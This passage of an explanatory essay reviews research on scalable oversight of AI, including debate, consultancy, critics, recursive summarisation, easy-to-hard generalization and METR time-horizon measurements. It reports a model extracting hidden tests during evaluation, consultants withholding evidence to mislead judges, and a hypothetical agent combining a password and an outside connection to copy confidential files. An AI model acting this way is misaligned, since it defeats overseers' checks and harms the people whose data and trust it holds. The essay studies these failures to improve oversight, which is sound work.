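The model is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a person working with an unreliable assistant can do better than either the person or the assistant alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and to ask about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether its responses contradicted each other.

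The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. The researchers also excluded one person from each task who had done very well without help. On the exam questions, the model raised people's average confidence by 26 points but their accuracy by only 18. Even at the highest confidence on the scale, the group was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they didn't know enough to check them.

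### Three handicaps

With another half hour, the participants could have read the story and answered the question themselves. Extra time would have helped them little on an exam question about an unfamiliar subject, because they lacked the knowledge to answer it.

*Hidden evidence* means the judge can't see something that would settle the question, such as a document. Showing it to the judge removes the handicap. *Missing subject knowledge* means the judge can see all the evidence but doesn't know the field, like a layperson looking at an X-ray. Training would remove this handicap, though it might take years. *Weaker reasoning* means the judge has the facts but can't work out what follows from them. A weak chess player sees the whole board and knows the rules but can't tell which move is best.

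If evidence is hidden from the judge, a debater can quote it. A judge who reasons less well than the debaters is closest to the one in the theory of debate, where debaters narrow a long argument down to a step the judge can follow. A judge's lack of subject knowledge is harder to deal with, because a debater's statement about the field may be only as reliable as the debater. If Lechner and colleagues are right that an AI's advantage consists mostly of knowledge, lack of subject knowledge is the handicap that matters most, but most debate experiments have tested hidden evidence.

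### Debates about a hidden text

Two early studies let judges see a story for a limited time instead of hiding it completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the story. Some judges also saw quotations that pointed to relevant passages, and others saw the quotations along with a written argument for each of two answers. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help.

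One possible reason was that the arguments didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgement. When judges had little incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% with the full exchange, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

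Later experiments hid the story completely from the judge and found that debate helped. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short extracts, and the software marked these as genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy represents the worst case of training on human approval, where a model has learned to argue for whatever the overseer will accept.

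Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar experiments with language models as debaters.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

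The debaters' skill made a large difference. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people to argue, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and picking the one preferred by a model standing in for the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

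The mistakes in the 2023 debates fit this pattern. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In consultancy, 52% of the wrong verdicts occurred because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would probably do more often.

Training debaters, rather than choosing among their arguments, also seems to help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained as consultants. In one test, each side made a single speech without seeing the other's, so the judge saw the same format in both cases. The two kinds of model started out equal, but after training, the debate models' speeches led to more accurate verdicts. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from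 training against an opponent, even if the opponent never gets to reply.

However, these results are little evidence of how judges with other handicaps would perform. Khan and colleagues point out that their judges lacked only information, and that debate depended on a tool that confirmed each quotation. Without the tool, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They also note that a stronger model may know things it can't cite. A judge choosing between two experts' uncited claims about chemistry is in much the same position as a judge with no quotation tool.

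### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. Only three of these involved an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

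Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. But a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than they would be with no help, so comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is a more demanding test. When the judges couldn't see the article, debate beat the unaided answer for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

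When the judge could see everything, most of this advantage disappeared. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate after a debate than alone, and for Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference could have been chance. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate. So did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself, but that judge had no disadvantage for debate to overcome. A weaker judge's errors on these tasks can come from missing subject knowledge or weaker reasoning, so the overall result doesn't show which problem debate failed to fix.

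Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. This is closer to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Judges then believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

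Judges may also start with mistaken beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. But the benefits of debate were greatest for people whose views already matched the scientific consensus. The sceptics had the most to correct, yet they gained less from debate and changed their minds in similar ways under both methods.

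### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when debate helps a judge who can see everything. It uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out an abstract rule and produce the right grid. These tasks mainly test the effect of weaker reasoning in the judge.

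A strong model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then states whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The consultancy version has no critic. It is a fairer baseline than the earlier kind of consultancy because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it considers wrong.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 75% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 43%. The table shows how many points debate added to this score and how often, according to the researchers' review of transcripts, judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

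| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
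| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no measurable effect in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The ability gap between the two models doesn't explain the pattern. The strong model's solve rate was 8.5 points higher than the judge's in the first pairing and 8.7 points higher in the gpt-oss pairing, but debate helped only in the first of these two.

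Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the problem and solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. For example, if the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can trace the program on that input. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken.

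In all five pairings, the strong model was better at recognising a right solution than at producing one, which is consistent with the claim that checking is easier than doing. It solved 60–74% of problems but judged solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. It was also better at checking than solving in the two pairings where debate failed, so a critic with this advantage can still be of no help to a judge that checks equally well.

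Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of them and were about as likely as before to reject correct ones. When the researchers removed the rounds of argument after the first critique, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Longer exchanges might still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.

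An answer followed by one critique and a verdict is also a single step of recursive reward modelling, with the critic as the helper. The experiment therefore supports both proposals, but it provides little evidence about the long exchanges that give debate its theoretical power.

Five pairings are too few to confirm the explanation. Both parts of the condition held in three pairings and both failed in two, so we can't tell from the data whether either part would be enough alone. Both may also only reflect how capable the models are. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after debate was within three points of the critic's own, so developers who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. A judge is most useful when the critic might lie, but these critics could choose their own side and had no training that rewarded them for misleading anyone.

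Developers who have some problems with known answers can test for a usable advantage before they rely on debate. They can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will also help with tasks such as designing experiments, where a critic might point out a hidden flaw, but they did not test this.

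### Does the checker have to be stronger?

A checker with different training may sometimes be as useful as a more capable one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model answer a question, then measured the probability that a second model assigned to the words of that answer. In their example, Llama 3 8B answers with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, which suggests that the answer may be wrong. Llama's own probabilities would not flag the error, because it was confident in its answer.

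Each method's score measures how reliably it ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU exam questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A larger difference in ability between the two models didn't improve the result. Some of the best scores came from pairs of similarly sized models from different families, probably because models with different training make different mistakes.

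On TriviaQA, where models must supply a fact instead of choosing from a list, stronger checkers did help. The average score was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A checker of similar ability may be missing the same facts as the model it checks.

Gorbett and Jana didn't test any checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Models of similar size can also differ in ability. In one of the best pairs, the checker answered 72% of the exam questions correctly and the other model 56%. So the results support using a varied set of models to flag doubtful answers, but they don't show that a weak model can oversee a strong one. A surprise score also comes with no reasoning for a human judge to check.

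Engels and colleagues varied the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversaw. In debates on questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable judges reached better verdicts, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests developers could keep debate working by improving the judge. But a judge 400 Elo points behind the debaters did barely better than guessing, and across the four oversight games in the study, success fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

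### Implications for the three proposals

When evidence is hidden from the judge, debate works well if the judge can confirm that quotations are genuine. Helpers in recursive reward modelling can also find relevant passages for the user. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Weak-to-strong generalization works poorly here because a supervisor who can't see the story is close to guessing between two answers, and a student can learn almost nothing from guesses. Developers should still give the judge the evidence where possible, since even Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge did best with it.

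Weak-to-strong generalization looks most useful when the judge lacks subject knowledge, since the strong model may already encode the facts and experts can test whether it has learned to report them. Debate and recursive reward modelling need some way to connect an unfamiliar claim to something the judge can check, such as a trusted reference work. Otherwise, the judge may believe whatever sounds plausible, as some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did. Asking models from different families could expose some false claims, but not those that all the models make.

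The best evidence supports giving a judge with weaker reasoning a critic who can point to a specific fault. The judge doesn't have to know how to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but judged solutions much better with a critic's help. The judge does need enough skill to test the critic's objection, and Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B may have lacked it. These results fit the 2019 suggestion that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though the threshold probably depends on the task.

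Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require the supervisor to follow an argument, but a weak reasoner tends to be wrong on the problems that need the most reasoning. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, students recovered almost none of the performance gap on chess puzzles when their supervisors were weakest. Developers could combine the methods by having a critic help the weak supervisor before it labels anything. Elasky and colleagues' judges approved fewer wrong solutions with such help, so labels made this way would contain fewer errors for a student to copy.

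## Can a long task be checked in short pieces?

Critics helped weaker judges on programs and puzzles that were short enough for the judge to read in full, and the researchers knew straight away which solutions were right. But people want AI agents to do work that lasts for days or has effects nobody sees for years. Debate and recursive reward modelling would divide such work into pieces that an overseer can judge. How well this works depends on what makes the task long.

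### Working time, dependent steps and delay

*Working time* is how long a person needs to do a task. *Dependent steps* are actions that each build on the results of earlier ones. *Feedback delay* is the time between the end of the work and when anyone can see how it turned out.

A task can be long in one of these ways and short in the others. Marking 1,000 exam papers takes one teacher weeks, but no paper depends on another, so fifty teachers could finish in a day. A computer can run a million dependent steps of a simple simulation in seconds. Planting an oak takes ten minutes, but it takes generations to find out whether the timber is any good.

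Researchers also measure task length in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures working time but doesn't add up work that could be divided among many people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, count the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions, even if an agent takes fifty.

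Wang and colleagues lengthen a task by either inserting steps that no agent can skip or joining several independent tasks. METR would probably count many of the joined tasks as several short ones. But joining tasks can create dependencies between them. For example, a robot that stacks cubes and then moves a sphere may have to check that it hasn't disturbed the stack.

### Halving a simulation

Irving and colleagues show how debate could check a very long chain of dependent steps if each step follows fixed rules. Suppose Alice states where every planet in a simulated solar system will be after 1,048,576 steps, and Bob says she is wrong.

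1. Alice states where the planets are at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half contains the error. Either the first half doesn't lead to Alice's midpoint, or the second half doesn't lead from that midpoint to her final answer.
3. Alice states the midpoint of the disputed half, and Bob chooses again.

Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so after 20 rounds only one step is left. The judge takes Alice's positions before that step, applies the rules once and compares the result with her positions after it.

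The same method had a serious weakness in the prime-counting example, where a Bob who could only guess would almost never reach the false claim. That matters less here because a computer can easily run a million steps, so Bob can run the whole simulation and see where Alice's version differs. He would have to guess only if the simulation were too long for him to run and he knew no shortcut.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole debate either. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. Their theorem still holds for such a judge, but they suspect real people would make more mistakes judging this way.

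Most long projects fit the method less well, because it requires Alice to write down the complete state at the midpoint and the judge to know what a correct step looks like. Nobody can fully describe a half-finished research project, and no rule determines what the researcher should do next.

### Why chance breaks the method

The halving method also fails if the steps are random. Suppose a simulated share price rises or falls by one penny at each step, with equal probability, and Alice reports 100 rises in a row. Whichever step Bob disputes, the judge will find it plausible, because any single rise had an even chance. But the report as a whole is misleading, because the chance of 100 rises in a row was about 1 in 10³⁰.

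Bob could point out that about half the steps should have been falls. Irving and colleagues think such statistics would expose some misleading runs, but they doubt that such a statistic always exists. Bob could also present a second run that is just as plausible and ends differently. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to cast doubt on a typical run that Alice reported honestly.

Another remedy is to fix all the random numbers before the debate, which makes the simulation deterministic again. The debaters would then have to predict one exact path. Irving and colleagues think realistic agents probably couldn't learn to do this in a chaotic system such as the weather, where tiny differences grow quickly. They left the problem open in 2018, and the random version of doubly-efficient debate later solved part of it, for tasks on which small errors in the estimates don't accumulate.

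### One debate per action

An agent that operates a robot or a computer can't plan every action in advance, because each action depends on the result of the previous one. Irving and colleagues therefore propose a separate debate about each action. A model that has learned to predict the judge's verdicts can decide most of these debates.

The number of debates grows with the number of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 realistic computer tasks. If the judge were wrong about 1% of actions, and its errors were independent, it would judge every action correctly in only about 4% of tasks of that length. Some of the mistakes would be harmless, and the agent could correct others later, but a few might be irreversible.

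A sequence of actions can also do harm when each one looks reasonable. Wang and colleagues describe a database agent that deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data, so nothing is left to restore when the move fails. Deleting an old backup is a normal part of such a job, but the agent does it too early. A debate about the deletion can still catch the mistake if Bob knows that the transfer is unfinished and the judge takes earlier actions into account.

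Harm that depends on later actions is more difficult to catch. Suppose an agent asks for a password to fix one fault, and two days later opens an outside connection to fix another. Together, the password and the connection would let it copy confidential files. When the agent asks for the password, Bob can only warn about something that may never happen, and Alice can truthfully reply that the fault needs fixing now. By the time the connection is debated, the agent already has the password.

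The 2018 proposal treats each debate as an independent game and includes no debate about the whole sequence. Developers could add one, in which Bob may cite any combination of actions in the agent's record. That would help with the password only if Bob notices the combination and the judge can see why it is dangerous.

### Summarising a book in passages

Leike and colleagues (2018) imagined AI helpers that would save a user from reading a whole novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages of fiction, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People supervised each stage by comparing a summary with the text it was made from, so they could judge a novel's summary without reading the novel.

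The researchers tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which averaged more than 100,000 words. People who had read the books rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. The best model's summaries scored a 6 in 5% of cases and a 5 in another 15%. Splitting the work made supervision much quicker, but the finished summaries were usually worse than a person's.

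Splitting the text caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that she had been asked for her hand in marriage. An overseer who checked the summary against the same passage could easily have approved it. In a mystery, the summary of chapter two may leave out a detail that looks trivial there but identifies the murderer in chapter thirty. Mistakes in lower-level summaries also carried over into higher-level ones, and many of the final summaries read like lists of events.

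Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they have the context that a person checking one passage at a time lacks. A debater who has read the book could supply that context by quoting the line that places the scene at a ball, and the judge would then settle the dispute in minutes. If the debater instead complains that the summary misses the point of the novel, there is no such line to quote, and the judge might have to read the book.

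### Results that have not happened yet

The readers in the OpenAI experiment could judge each summary as soon as it was finished, but the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem, Leike and colleagues' example, take years to appear. Debaters could split a forecast of those effects into claims about how fast the altered insects breed, what eats them and what else those animals eat. A judge could compare each claim with existing studies. But all the evidence comes from before the release, and the forecast depends on the claim that nothing else important will happen. Splitting the argument further doesn't help the judge check that claim.

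Extra overseers don't help much either when a result takes ten years to arrive. A thousand people can read a thousand chapters in the time it takes one person to read one, but they can't shorten that wait. Developers could run many trials at once, but each version of the model learns from the results of the previous one, so five rounds of training would take fifty years.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this delay in an economic model where the cost of verification depends on human time and how quickly feedback arrives. They note that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They expect a growing number of long tasks that AI can do almost for free but people can't afford to verify. This prediction comes from a model rather than from measurement, though the pattern of early AI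 products fits it.

Developers who can't wait for a result can reward the process instead. An *outcome reward* scores what the agent achieved, while a *process reward* scores each step as the agent proposes or takes it. For the new gene, a process reward might favour laboratory trials, a release on an isolated island and a plan for stopping.

The best-known comparisons between supervising each step and supervising only the final answer come from mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two methods produced about as many right answers, but more of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning when only the final answer was rewarded. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and trained one reward model on human labels for each step and another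 on final answers. When each model had to pick the best of many solutions, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers.

In both studies, people could tell whether a step was valid without waiting for a result. With the gene, however, the overseer has to predict the consequences of an island release to judge whether it is a good step, so the process reward is based on a forecast instead of the missing result. If the forecast is wrong, the agent learns the error. The overseer also has to know something about how to do the task, which reward modelling was supposed to make unnecessary.

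Process rewards do help prevent harmful sequences of steps. An agent that learns from final results may discover a series of innocent-looking steps that leads to a high score in a way nobody wanted. If the reward for each step depends only on what the overseer thinks of it at the time, the later score gives the agent no reason to set up such a series. The agent can still do harm through steps whose dangers neither it nor the overseer foresees.

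### Does duration measure difficulty?

So far length has been an obstacle for the overseer. METR uses it to measure what AI agents can do. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted this curve:

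probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

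By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

These figures don't show how long a task people can safely hand over. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, so even the longest are easy to verify. METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Success on a twelve-hour task of this kind is therefore little evidence that a model can do an equally long task that only a person can judge.

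Working time also depends heavily on the worker. In Kwa and colleagues' study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times, so METR compares its tasks to those of a new employee with little background knowledge.

Even with the same kind of worker, tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than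 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The longest tasks are also the hardest to time. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Errors in the human times make any single horizon less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any variation.

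Cheating adds to the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden tests or answers, and its estimated horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts. An automatic check can provide poor oversight if the agent has hours to look for a way around it.

### Short steps and long workflows

Like duration, the number of steps is an imperfect measure of difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Wang and colleagues tested this on web, operating-system, robotics and database tasks. As tasks got longer, agents increasingly failed because they planned badly or forgot an earlier constraint. But the number of steps agents could handle varied by field. Robot agents can fail on tasks that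 need only a few actions in sequence, while web agents cope with similar numbers.

OSWORLD 2.0 shows that an agent can do much of a long task well and still fail to complete it. The benchmark's median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim from messy receipts, finds missing details in an earlier report and has to respond to an email that arrives halfway through. In the June 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available marks when the researchers gave credit for partial progress. On the longest workflows, almost no attempt succeeded but partial scores stayed high, so an overseer who checked only the pieces would have seen a lot of competent work in attempts that failed.

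Length explained only part of the agents' difficulty, since many tasks that people find easy remained hard for them. The agents could operate the programs well enough, but they guessed instead of asking the user, missed new information and skipped final checks.

Work inside companies may be messier still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures for real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from the extrapolation, which isn't METR's own measurement.

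METR has begun testing models on less tidy tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. In one task, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

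In *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a May 2026 forum post, the group Fulcrum explains that time alone measures difficulty only if, once we know how long a task takes a person, no other fact about the task helps predict whether an AI will succeed. A clear two-hour task and a fuzzy two-hour task would then be equally hard. Fulcrum doubts this, and argues that a test set with too few fuzzy tasks makes models look more capable than they are.

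Fulcrum would record several properties of each task, including its value, how long similar work takes in practice and how much help a person gave the AI. Its preferred single measure is the combined cost of human and AI labour, which lets people in a study use AI as they normally would. But the price of AI labour keeps falling, so researchers would periodically need new sets of tasks.

A longer list of properties may not be enough. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on various factors, and its author thought afterwards that simple, measurable properties don't easily describe what AI is good at. Fulcrum's list also has a gap for oversight, because it doesn't separate the effort of checking a result from the effort of producing it.

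### Which lengths each proposal can handle

| Proposal | Long working time | Many dependent steps | Long feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes, if the dispute comes down to a short passage or a single fault | Yes, if the steps follow fixed rules and the debaters can state the midpoints; only partly if they are random or the harm comes from their combination | No; the judge can only compare forecasts |
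| Recursive reward modelling | Yes, if the helpers' summaries keep what matters | Partly; helpers can search the record, but someone must judge how the steps fit together | No; the helpers can only forecast |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Possibly, if a hurried supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate | Untested; it doesn't require splitting the task | Only by learning from forecasts or from past cases with known results |

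There is some further evidence that recursive reward modelling can help with long tasks. Wang and colleagues used a language model to explain what had gone wrong in failed attempts, based on their records. On 40 records, its explanations agreed closely with those of human experts, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A helper like this could save an overseer hours of reading. But the model was told that each attempt had failed, whereas an overseer usually has to find that out first.

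Weak-to-strong generalization has the least evidence on long tasks, because Burns and colleagues tested only short answers. A supervisor with ten minutes to review a week's work will make many mistakes, and a student model might filter out the careless ones. But if hurried supervisors all approve work that looks finished, the student can learn to produce work that looks finished whether or not it is.

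## Does training on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

Developers could avoid weak labels by training a model only on tasks that people can label correctly, and hoping that it applies the same skill to tasks they can't. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. For example, developers might train a model to recognise right answers to high-school physics questions, then rely on its judgments about physics research.

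An "easy" question could be one that a child can answer, one that takes few steps, or one that most AI models already get right. A question can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another, so the claim that training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones means little until someone defines "easy". Studies with different definitions have reached opposite conclusions.

### Seven measures of hardness

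The most encouraging results come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which uses seven measures of how hard a question is.

| Measure | A question is harder if | Closest sense of "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Grade level | It comes from a later school year or from college | Expertise gap |
| Expert rating | An expert rates it 3 instead of 1 | Unclear; experts may weigh several things |
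| Cognitive skill | It requires analysis or evaluation instead of memory | None |
| Question length | It has more words | None |
| Answer length | The answer has more characters | None |
| Reasoning steps | The answer combines more intermediate results | Computational difficulty, and slightly longer horizon |
| Model-based measure | Smaller AI models give the right answer a lower probability | Expertise gap, with the smaller models as overseers |

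Hase and colleagues also describe kinds of hardness that none of these measures records directly. A question may be hard because people with similar expertise disagree about the answer, or because experts know how to find the answer but need a costly experiment to do so.

The measures barely agree with one another. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the model-based measure had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any human measure, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. Expert ratings were almost unrelated to grade level, partly because exam writers include easy and hard questions for every grade. The models' accuracy still fell as questions got harder on any of the measures, so each one tracks difficulty to some extent. But a model that generalizes from third-grade questions to eighth-grade ones may not generalize from two-step problems to eight-step ones.

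### Almost as good as training on hard questions

Hase and colleagues mainly tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They used three training methods: putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and adjusting a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 examples.

They then compared the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training:

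supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no training, 57% after training on easy questions and 58% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions has recovered 7/8 of the gap, or about 88%. The baseline for this measure is the same model without training, whereas the baseline for PGR is a weaker supervisor.

The table shows the results for examples in the prompt. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no trivia questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

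| Questions | Measure of hardness | Gap recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | High school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

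The result for ARC by grade level is precise, but the StrategyQA result is compatible with no benefit. The gap that easy training could recover was also sometimes small. On ARC questions of all levels, accuracy rose only from 86% with no examples to 92% with ten.

A model can't learn college physics from ten examples, so the examples must mostly draw out what it already knows. Hase and colleagues accept this, which is why they treat the model trained on hard questions as the upper limit. They don't think the model merely learns the test's format from the examples, because third-grade questions from ARC also helped with college questions from MMLU. But both sets contain four-option multiple-choice questions, which the researchers presented in the same layout, so format could explain some of the gain.

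The benefit shrank as the gap widened. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones if people label the easy ones more accurately. In one test on MMLU, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. This is a good argument for training on easy questions where experts are scarce, as long as the model already has the knowledge.

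### Three definitions in one appendix

Burns and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization in an appendix to their 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, and their results depended on the definition.

In the chess experiments, a puzzle's difficulty is its rating, which is based on how often people solve it. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300 improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, the models did no better than with no training, and sometimes slightly worse.

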